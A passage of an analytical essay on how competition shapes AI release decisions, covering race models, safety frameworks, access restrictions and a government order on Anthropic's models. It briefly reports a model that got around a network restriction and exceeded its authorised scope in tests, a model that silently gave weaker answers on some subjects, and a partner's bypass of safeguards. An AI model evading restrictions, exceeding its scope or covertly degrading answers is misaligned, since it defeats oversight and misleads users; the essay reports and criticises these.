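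The paper solves for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), or complete safety if that value exceeds 1. Teams therefore take less care when there are more rivals or more enmity between teams. They take more care when μ is large, because ability then affects the result more than cutting corners does.

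The paper also gives formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% |

Knowing each other's capabilities increases the danger because teams can tell when cutting corners would help them. If every team's capability is public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is very little when the lead is narrow. AI developers are probably closest to this case, since they publish test scores and can try each other's products.

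There are exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When μ and enmity are both low, the race can be safer if teams know everyone's capability than if they know only their own.

The percentages are not forecasts for security models. The paper describes a single race with one winner, whereas several developers can sell models at the same time and restrict them again later. It also leaves out customers and regulators who might punish carelessness. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, such as giving every team the same enmity. Their model may be too optimistic in assuming that the winner suffers fully from a disaster it causes, since a real developer may bear only a small share of the damage.

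### Why careful developers can still release too soon

A dangerous release can happen even without rivalry between developers. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some action alone. If each follows their own judgement, someone will act more often than is best, because only one person has to underestimate the harm.

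Suppose five developers each have a similar model that would do more harm than good if released, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so the chance that at least one releases is 67%. With ten developers, it would be 89%.

In practice the mistakes would not be fully independent, because developers use many of the same tests and sometimes hire the same testing firm. If all five always made the mistake together, the chance of a release would be only 20%, but all five models would then come out at once.

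A developer that knows about this problem can demand stronger evidence before it releases a model. To bring the chance that at least one of the five makes a mistake back down to 20%, each would have to reduce its own to about 4%.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should give weight to what the others would decide. A critical essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points out that they concede that history does not clearly support the principle. People who act without general agreement sometimes do a lot of good. For example, if Saxe is right that closed models should be opened to all defenders, a developer that waits for the others to agree leaves defenders without a useful tool.

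### Safety rules that depend on competitors

Developers have made allowances for competition in their own safety rules. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

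The clause makes sense if attackers can already use an equally capable model, since OpenAI's restrictions would then mostly hinder defenders. But it lets the least careful developer influence how careful the others are, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the conditions. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause soon after OpenAI published it.

It is unclear whether the clause still applies. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but in August it announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* explains that models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. No replacement text appears to be public.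 OpenAI justified the release of Astra in September by the strength of its own safeguards, an argument that doesn't depend on the clause.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

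This is close to the result in *Racing to the Precipice*, where the leading team's care depends on the size of its lead. One argument for the change is that a pause by a company without a lead leaves less careful companies in front. However, a promise to pause matters most when a company has the most to lose by pausing, which is when rivals are close behind.

Six weeks later, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview although no rule required it to, so it was evidently still willing to hold back a product after dropping the promise. But Anthropic had a large lead in exploit writing at the time, so the case doesn't show what it would do without that lead.

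### Has testing become shorter?

Complaints about shortened tests predate the current security models. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI staff felt pressured to finish safety tests of the company's GPT-4o model within a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful. In April 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which came out in 2023.

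The evidence from more recent models is mixed. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 27 days after warning that it might have Critical cyber capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised in August to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model before release. AISI tested it for four days before launch.

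Four days was enough for AISI's simulated attacks because automated runs can happen in parallel. Other checks are harder to speed up. People who try to trick a classifier need time to learn how it responds, and the developer needs time to fix the flaws they find and have them try again.

The number of days is therefore poor evidence that a decision was rushed. A list of planned checks, with the date the developer completed each one, would be much better evidence.

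### One week in June

The release of Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented case of a developer quickly changing its position. On 28 May 2026, when it launched Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic wrote that models as capable as Mythos Preview needed stronger cyber safeguards before general release. It reported "swift progress" on these safeguards and expected to offer such models to all its customers "in the coming weeks".

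Anthropic announced Glasswing's expansion on 2 June and wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet developed. On 9 June it released Fable 5 and described the new safeguards as "now robust enough for a general release".

In *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, attributes the timing of the release largely to greater confidence in the safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) adds that the company tested the model internally and had outsiders attack it before release.

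Anthropic also wrote that its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". In the report on the model's tests, it explains that it put the robustness and coverage of its classifiers first "in order to launch Fable more quickly", and planned to make them more precise afterwards.

On 2 June, Anthropic said the main difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise. On 9 June, it claimed they were strong but admitted they were imprecise. A classifier that blocks most security requests is much easier to build than one that distinguishes defenders from attackers. Anthropic seems to have accepted more wrongful refusals instead of waiting until it could avoid them, which may explain much of the change within a week.

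Two other explanations are possible. The statement of 2 June may have been out of date when Anthropic published it, because the safeguards were nearly finished. Or Anthropic may have lowered its standard for strength as well, to launch on time.

The test results give some support to the claim that the safeguards were strong. One outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful single requests about cyber attacks, and the model complied with none of them, even when the partner used any of 30 publicly known tricks. Outsiders also spent 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, but that result is less informative because 25 people could put in that many hours in one 40-hour week.

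AISI made progress towards such a jailbreak in a short trial, which is more troubling because Anthropic released the model anyway. The decision to release was rushed if Anthropic considered it necessary for AISI to finish testing. But Anthropic says only that outside testers contribute to its launch decisions, not that they must finish testing or approve the release.

This evidence shows that the decision was fast, but nobody has shown that it was rushed. A dated record of Anthropic's release requirements could show whether it was, especially if it included the requirements in place on 2 June.

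In September Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for the next version, Fable 5.1. This is only weak evidence about whether the decision was right, because Anthropic had changed the safeguards by then.

The case also adds an option missing from the invented example. Instead of waiting a week, the developer could release the model with broad blocks. Suppose the blocks reduce the chance of the attack by the same one percentage point but cost only 5% of the week's sales, or $2.5 million. They would save the developer $20 million in expected damage, so it would add them out of self-interest. Competition may therefore lead developers to release models with crude safeguards rather than none, and legitimate users, including defenders, bear much of the burden.

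### Investors, stock listings and staff

Anthropic had a lot of money at stake when it released Fable 5. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026), it had raised $65 billion in late May at a valuation of $965 billion, overtaking OpenAI for the first time. On 1 June it confidentially submitted draft paperwork for a stock listing. Garfinkle's *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* (2026) also describes the two companies as racing to list.

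A company preparing to sell shares has a reason to show investors its best product. Fable 5 cost twice as much to use as Opus 4.8, so delaying it also meant giving up sales at a higher price. But this evidence is only circumstantial. Nolan notes that the release came just over a week after the filing, but neither she nor Axios reports that an investor or employee asked for an earlier date. Anthropic had also announced, before it filed, that it planned to release such a model within weeks.

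A stock listing could encourage caution too. If an attack cut a $965 billion company's value by 5%, its shareholders would lose about $48 billion, more than the $20 billion of damage in the example. A week of testing that reduced the chance of such an attack by one percentage point would be worth about $480 million to them. The listing would encourage caution only if investors expect people to trace the attack to the company's model. Investors also notice a delayed product immediately, whereas an attack may never happen.

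There is some evidence of pressure on staff at OpenAI. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, on work the company had stopped in August. She said people could not continue until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. This is evidence of restraint, but it also gives researchers a reason to want quick approval. Jakob Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, cited urgency about similar developments outside the company as a reason to improve safety practices.

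### When developers held back

Competition does not always lead to earlier releases. A rival could have taken advantage of Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview, but within days The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly following Anthropic's lead in restricting access to powerful cybersecurity AI* described OpenAI's plans to offer a security model only to a small group of companies. OpenAI had already started its trusted access programme in February, so it was not simply copying Anthropic.

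The example is ambiguous because OpenAI followed Anthropic in restricting its most permissive model but also competed with Anthropic by selling GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards. GPT-5.5 rivalled Mythos Preview at many security tasks.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence. OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October 2026, but on 28 September Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI was shelving it because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

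OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, confirms that the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It says that OpenAI now uses safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use) and that the new requirements slow its releases. In September, OpenAI had also halted training of its most capable models for 11 days after one of them got around a network restriction.

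Holding back was easier for OpenAI because Astra was already on sale, so it lost income from an improvement rather than from its main product, and it launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It was also easier because a model that exceeds its instructions can harm paying customers, who would blame OpenAI directly. OpenAI would bear less of the damage if a criminal used a model that followed its instructions to harm strangers. The shelving therefore shows that OpenAI will delay a product over a serious fault, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI would do so over the risk of misuse by customers.

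### Making developers pay for damage

Liability means that a developer must compensate people harmed by its decisions. In the invented example, the developer releases early because it bears only a tenth of the damage. If the law raised that share above a quarter, the developer would wait the extra week.

Making the developer pay for all the damage could instead cause it to wait too long. Suppose that late in testing, another week would prevent $60 million of damage on average but cost users $100 million in lost benefits. Society would be better off with a release, but a fully liable developer would wait, because it would save $60 million and lose only $50 million in sales. In this example, making the developer pay for half the damage gives it the right incentive in both cases, because it also receives half of the users' benefit as sales.

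Courts would find it hard to set any share accurately. If a thief breaks into the dental company's appointment software with an exploit written by a model, the company may not know which model he used. The company might also have to prove that he could not have broken in without the model. A zero data retention arrangement could leave no stored conversation to use as evidence.

Liability also works only if the developer can pay. Anthropic could probably survive a $2 billion claim, but a small company would go bankrupt, so the threat of a larger claim would not make it more careful. The same problem applies when a court cannot reach a foreign developer of open-weight models.

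### Agreeing on a slower pace

If all developers wait, none loses customers to a rival. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something like this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others.

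The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the call to slow down and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. The commitment on evaluators was easier to accept, because a company can let evaluators in without delaying a product. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

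In *Racing to the Precipice*, halving the enmity between five teams that know each other's capabilities reduces the chance of disaster from 67% to 45% in the example above. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams cooperate by building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. They also point out that secrecy can make a race safer but makes it harder for teams to trust each other enough to reach an agreement.

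An agreement would also have to include enough developers. If four of the five developers in the earlier example waited for reliable evidence, the fifth would still have a 20% chance of releasing its model by mistake. That is much better than 67%, but a developer outside the agreement could attract the customers the others turned away. Competition law may be another obstacle, since companies usually can't legally agree to delay their products, even for a good reason.

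### Setting a fixed testing period

A government could require every developer to wait for the same period, such as 30 days, before opening a model with a dangerous capability. This would reduce the cost of waiting, because competitors could not use the time to get ahead. Suppose $35 million of the $50 million in lost sales in the example would go to competitors. If they had to wait too, the developer would lose only $15 million during the week. That is less than the $20 million it gains from testing, so it would wait even if its share of the damage did not increase.

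A fixed period is also easy to check, because outsiders need only two dates. But its length doesn't depend on what the tests find. Thirty days might keep a small improvement to an existing model from defenders for longer than necessary. It might also be too short for a model as new as Mythos Preview was in April, and a developer could treat the end of the period as permission to release the model.

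OpenAI currently holds work back until the work meets a standard, rather than for a fixed period. The delay can therefore last as long as the problem requires, but OpenAI sets the standard itself and can change it when a competitor gets close. A government could combine the two approaches by requiring a minimum delay, with the release requirements published when it starts. The delay should start when outside testers receive the finished model with its final safeguards. Otherwise, a developer could submit an early version and keep changing it until the last day.

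## What developers gain by restricting access

A developer that holds a model back loses sales, but it can also gain benefits unrelated to safety. When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026, some critics suspected that it had such benefits in mind, and that a restriction may help the developer even where it does little for safety. The developer may sincerely believe the model is dangerous and still choose the restriction that suits its business.

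Restricting access to a model could benefit its developer in four ways. The restriction attracts publicity, because people tend to assume that a product too dangerous to sell must be powerful. Scarcity may let the developer charge more. A developer with too few chips to serve every customer gets a respectable reason to turn some away. Rivals also find it harder to copy a model they can't use.

### Publicity

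If a developer restricted access to a model mainly as advertising, outsiders who checked its claims would probably find them false. The developer would also control what users could say about the model, and would lift the restriction once the attention had brought in customers.

Daniel Stenberg of cURL called the launch a marketing stunt, and others made milder versions of the charge. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the decision to restrict access with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019, and concludes that Anthropic's caution may be justified but has "elements of a publicity stunt". Malik (2026), a writer and investor, objects that Anthropic named the model and controls both who gets it and what story people hear about it.

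Anthropic replied that it had acted purely for safety, according to *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026). In *Claude Mythos #2*, the AI blogger Zvi called the limited release necessary and every alternative vastly worse.

The model's abilities were real, but critics were right that its lead was narrower than some headlines implied. Anthropic had some control over what the public heard at first, because partners had signed confidentiality terms. In May it loosened those terms to let partners share findings with other companies, governments and the press, as ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* reports. Anthropic said the partners had asked for confidentiality, which is plausible because few companies want outsiders to know about unfixed flaws in their products.

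The restriction has also lasted too long to be a publicity stunt. In November, seven months after the launch, the public still could not use the model's full security abilities.

Anthropic expected attention. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos* reports that a data leak in March exposed drafts of the company's announcement, which described the model as "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and outlined a plan to start with a small group of customers. But an honest warning about a powerful product also advertises it, so the publicity is weak evidence of Anthropic's motive.

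### Prices and free credits

A developer that restricted access to raise its price would charge far more than the model cost to run and keep the price high while access stayed scarce. Anthropic published the Preview's price in *Claude Project Glasswing* and now lists much lower prices for Mythos 5.2, the version it released in November.

| Model | Per million tokens read | Per million tokens written | Cost of a job that reads 10 million and writes 1 million |
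|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | $25 | $125 | $375 |
| Mythos 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $120 |
| Mythos 5.2, fast mode | $16 | $80 | $240 |

The standard price fell by 68% while access was still restricted, which is evidence against a lasting scarcity premium. Competition may explain part of the fall, because OpenAI had begun to offer its own strong security models.

It is harder to say whether the original price was inflated, because Anthropic has not published what the model costs to run. The leaked drafts called the model "very expensive for us to serve". Zvi thought the price was about right for a model one level above Claude Opus.

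Many early users also paid little or nothing, which would be odd if Anthropic were trying to get as much money as possible from a few buyers. If Anthropic had divided its $100 million in credits equally among its roughly 200 members as of June, each would have received $500,000, enough for at least 25 searches like the one Anthropic ran on OpenBSD. The credits cost Anthropic less than $100 million if its price was above its running costs, and they may have created paying customers.

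A small membership is also a poor way to maximise sales. Suppose 100,000 customers would have paid $8 per unit of usage, while 200 paid $25. Each of the 200 would have to use 160 times as much as an ordinary customer to bring in the same total revenue.

However, a developer that thinks a model is too dangerous for general sale earns more by selling it to a few vetted customers than by withholding it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, published in June, points out that the two companies can keep dangerous abilities away from the public and still make money from them while they consider stock listings.

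### Scarce computing power

If Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it could not serve more customers, there should be signs that its capacity was strained before April, and access should have widened as that capacity grew. The company would also have had more reason to limit how much people used the model than what they used it for.

*Anthropic's Capacity Crisis*, from the newsletter LongYield (2026), reports that Anthropic tightened Claude's usage limits during busy weekday hours in late March because demand was outgrowing its supply of chips. The leaked drafts are better evidence of strain because they came from Anthropic. In them, the company said it was working to make the model "much more efficient before any general release", so cost was already one obstacle before the public heard any explanation for the restriction.

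Complaints about reliability added to the suspicion of a shortage, but they are weaker evidence of one because Anthropic blamed a month-long decline in its programming agent on engineering mistakes, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (2026).

The White House objected when Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, in addition to the original 50. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that White House AI adviser David Sacks and other officials believed Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors and worried that serving 120 organisations would slow the government's own use of the model. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* adds that Anthropic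 was considering a new funding round partly to pay for running Mythos at scale.

Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Neither side published figures. The reply was about the proposed expansion, so it does not show how much capacity Anthropic had when it made its decision in April.

Access widened quickly in early June, when Anthropic expanded Glasswing and released Claude Fable 5 to the public. This timing is equally consistent with an easing shortage and with Anthropic's statement that it had been waiting for better safeguards.

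A shortage of computing power can't explain why Fable blocks only the exploit, because writing an exploit takes no more computing power than writing any other program of the same length and difficulty. But a shortage probably did make the April restriction cheaper for Anthropic, because a company that can't serve everyone loses few sales by turning people away.

### Protection against copying

A restriction designed to stop copying would exclude rival developers and block the requests most useful to them, even requests that wouldn't help an attacker. Project Glasswing doesn't fit this well, because its launch partners included Google and Microsoft, which build their own models. However, members could use Mythos Preview only to find and fix vulnerabilities, according to ProMarket, a publication on competition policy.

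Fable 5 fits it much better. On the day of its release, readers of its 319-page system card found that the model would give weaker answers to some requests about building advanced AI without telling the user. Willison quotes the passage, which gives training systems and AI chip design as examples. Anthropic could weaken an answer by changing the request before it reached the model, adjusting the model's internal signals, or adding a small set of specially trained weights.

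Fable's hidden limits depended on the subject of the request, so they could also affect a researcher with no interest in copying Claude. When Fable detected distillation, a way of copying a model, it notified the user. Some accounts confuse the two measures, such as Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, which describes silent limits on users suspected of trying to replicate Anthropic's technology.

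Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. But if those organisations used Claude as much as the average customer, Fable would weaken about 30% of the answers they received.

Anthropic justified the limits on both safety and business grounds, saying that recent models could accelerate their own development and that its terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports criticism from Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser. Howard objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Ball said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic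 behavior by labs".

Howard's objection is strong. If the danger is that AI research moves too fast, a limit that exempts the leading company leaves much of that danger and increases the company's lead. Anthropic could answer that it is more careful than its rivals, but outsiders would have to take its word for it.

Within two days of the release, Anthropic apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the limits visible. It did not promise to remove them. It also warned that users might see more mistaken blocks while it refined the classifiers.

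Such hidden limits would be especially harmful in security work. If the dental company's programmer asked for a review of her invoice page and got a deliberately weak one, she might think the page was safe. Fable's security blocks were visible from the start, so she would at least know to look for help elsewhere.

### Winners and losers among security firms

Early access can also change which security companies succeed. Axios's June article describes Anthropic and OpenAI as a new centre of power in the industry, because they help decide which firms can use the best models. Organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

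A firm with early access can fix its products before its competitors fix theirs. One release from Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing launch partner, contained over five times as many patches as usual, according to Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update*. The firm can also learn how to build products around the model, and it gets results it can advertise. The Hacker News' *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (2026) describes a six-hour Mythos run in which the security company Chainguard confirmed more than a dozen flaws in one open-source project. Most of them let an attacker run commands without logging in.

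An excluded firm has to compete with weaker tools, and flaws in its own products may stay unfixed for longer. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular told SC Media that "the rest of us are still outside the club" (*Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release*).

The harm to excluded firms was limited because they could apply for OpenAI's programme, whose models were about as good at many tasks, and because Anthropic let any organisation apply for Mythos in October. Their disadvantage was therefore greatest for about six months, and mostly in exploit writing. Nobody has shown how many customers or contracts they lost. In June, Axios still considered it unclear whether firms with access would build products that others couldn't match.

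In ProMarket, Madhavi Singh argues that Glasswing could break competition law and needs oversight to keep it from becoming a front for an illegal cartel. Her concern is reasonable, because the project brings together large competing companies and gives them a tool that other competitors lack. Companies that meet to discuss software flaws could also discuss prices or future products. But that possibility isn't evidence that they have formed a cartel, and sharing details of a flaw usually helps customers. No court or competition authority appears to have acted over Glasswing.

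### Whether the members fit Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic defends its choice of partners by saying it picked those whose software many people depend on. It said in June that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic.

Most of the 11 outside launch partners fit this well. Apple, Google and Microsoft make operating systems, Amazon runs servers for other companies, Cisco makes network equipment, and the Linux Foundation supports software used in much of the internet. Security firms can qualify too. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, another partner, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. JPMorganChase is a less obvious choice because other organisations don't build on its software, but a successful attack on the bank could harm millions of customers.

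The same list also fits a commercial explanation. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Mythos Preview through their cloud services, and Anthropic had made deals for computing capacity with Amazon, Google and Broadcom. At least four of the 11 therefore had business ties with Anthropic. Very large technology companies tend to have both many users and many business partners, so their presence on the list doesn't show whether their users or their business ties mattered more.

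The organisations Anthropic left out at first are more revealing. Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to 15 countries* notes that the first group was mainly large technology and security companies, with few organisations from power, water or healthcare. Anthropic added more from these sectors in June. SC Media, citing the Financial Times, lists new members including Okta, Samsung, the New York Stock Exchange, NATO and the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA. Okta's sign-in service and Samsung's phones clearly fit the defence. ENISA fits it poorly because it mainly advises and coordinates others, though that could be a good reason to admit it.

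Anthropic's explanation therefore accounts for most of the known members, but not for why it chose one security firm over a rival with as many users. Outsiders can't properly examine that choice while most of the roughly 200 names are secret.

### What outsiders would need to know

A restriction can be justified even if the developer profits from it, because the justification depends on how much harm the restriction prevents and how much it hinders defenders. The developer's motives don't change either of these, so a sincere developer can still impose a useless restriction.

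Motives matter more when outsiders have to rely on the developer's word. A company that benefits from a restriction has a reason to overstate the danger, admit its business partners first and keep the restriction after it has stopped helping. Four disclosures would make this easier to detect:

- **Criteria.** The developer would publish its entry conditions before choosing members, including how it ranks organisations that all qualify. Anthropic now does part of this for its verification programme, but it never did so for Glasswing's invitations.
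- **Refusals.** Totals by type of organisation and reason would show whether the developer turned away its partners' competitors more often than similar applicants. It would not have to name anyone.
- **Prices.** The developer would publish what it charges for the restricted and public versions of a model, and which types of organisation received free credits. If two versions cost the same to run, a higher price for the restricted one is a charge for permission.
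- **End dates.** The developer would set a date for reviewing the restriction, or a condition for ending it, such as the release of an open-weight model with the same ability. To continue past that point, it would have to publish new evidence.

Publishing a full list of members would help too, but attackers could use it to choose which accounts to steal. A developer could avoid this risk by giving the names in confidence to an independent auditor, who could compare them with the criteria and the refusals.

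## Who has the authority to decide

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it or its restricted version, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The case raises three questions that are easy to confuse: who is able to grant or block access, who has the legal power to do so, and who should. In June, Anthropic ran the models, and the government claimed the legal power to restrict them. Lawyers doubted that the government had this power, and security researchers doubted that it had used the power well.

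### The June order

The order came in a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, to Dario Amodei. According to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to a "foreign person" anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. If the dental company's programmer were a Canadian working in Ohio on a temporary visa, the order would cover her. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

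The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Collecting passports would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that a business customer's foreign employees could also reach the models indirectly, through company software that passes on their requests.

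| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with other partners to follow |

On 26 June the government allowed the version with fewer safeguards and kept blocking the one with more. Fortune took this as a sign that officials were still wary of making the technology widely available. The choice makes sense if the government trusted its checks on users more than Fable's classifiers.

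### Why the government acted

Lutnick's letter gave no reason, but both sides soon offered one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's account as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a way past Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, which had revealed a few minor flaws.

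Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later confirmed that the partner was Amazon. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Homeland Security News Wire mentions a second reported trigger, unauthorised access to restricted models, which presumably includes the Discord group's use of Mythos Preview.

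Anthropic tested other models on the same material. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If these results are correct, the bypass added almost nothing to what attackers could already do.

Anthropic ran that comparison itself and had the most to gain from the result. The comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers got from Fable, not what somebody else might get by developing the same technique. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that the findings had convinced officials that more serious bypasses would soon follow. That was a good reason to retest Fable urgently but a weaker reason to withdraw it worldwide, because no developer can rule out future bypasses, and the same argument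 would apply to every capable model on sale.

### What ended the order

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It acknowledged that the classifier would also block harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI, the government's testing centre, checked the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If CAISI did consider the old safeguards extremely strong, its testers may have disagreed with the officials who issued the order, or the officials may have acted before asking them.

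Lutnick's letter lifting the order listed three conditions, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

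None of these conditions specifies how secure a model must be. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick described the aim as "alignment" with US interests, while CyberScoop quotes him writing about alignment across the US government. Another developer couldn't tell from either phrase whether its own model would pass.

### What the order cost defenders

Fable was unavailable for about 19 days. In the earlier example with 1,000 software flaws, a company that fixes 30% of its remaining flaws each month would fix about 20% of them in that time. Open-source projects that fix 2% a month would fix just over 1%.

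Those figures are upper limits on the delay, because some repairs continued after defenders lost the models. Defenders could still patch known flaws and use Opus 4.8, and some Glasswing members kept Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 had also been available for only three days, so few partners can have come to depend on it.

Homeland Security News Wire argues that the restrictions also caused widespread uncertainty in the security market and risked wasting a short opportunity to strengthen American networks. Even after the restrictions end, a hospital that fears another sudden order may not build its repair work around the best model. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes a security researcher who reviewed Amazon's findings. She said that Amazon's researchers had asked what normal defenders would ask, and called the government's response an "own goal".

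This criticism is strongest for Fable's users, who lost access to the model because of a bypass that seems to have exposed only ordinary abilities. It would be weaker if the government had found a way to make Fable write exploits for hardened browsers, since 19 days of lost repairs could then be a small loss by comparison.

### Who can open or close a model in practice

Anthropic and the cloud companies that host its models control users' accounts. The US government doesn't, but it can threaten penalties severe enough to make Anthropic switch a model off.

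The government can sometimes restrict access to a model just by asking. On the day the government let some organisations use Mythos 5 again, OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI limited the model to a small group of vetted partners and shared their details with the authorities, GDN Online reports. No export order required OpenAI to do this, but the government had shown two weeks earlier what could happen to a developer that refused, which presumably made its request more persuasive. OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that the process was not quite "optimal".

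The administration had also asked Anthropic to pause the release but failed to persuade the company, according to an official cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The article concludes that developers now need the government's permission to release a leading model. That overstates the law, but the practical difference may be small for a company that wants to avoid an order.

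Governments have much less power to obtain access than to block it. A licence permits Anthropic to serve a foreign customer but doesn't oblige it to. No government in the 2026 cases described here forced a developer to let it use a model.

### How states gained and lost access

In February the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company was still fighting the decision in court in June. The NSA is an intelligence agency within the department, yet it had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing. The June order did not apply to American citizens, but parts of the NSA still lost access to Mythos 5 because of it, according to GovConWire.

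A government doesn't always act as one body. One part of the Defense Department was using a product from Anthropic, which the department's leaders had blacklisted. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order and cited it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to exclude the company.

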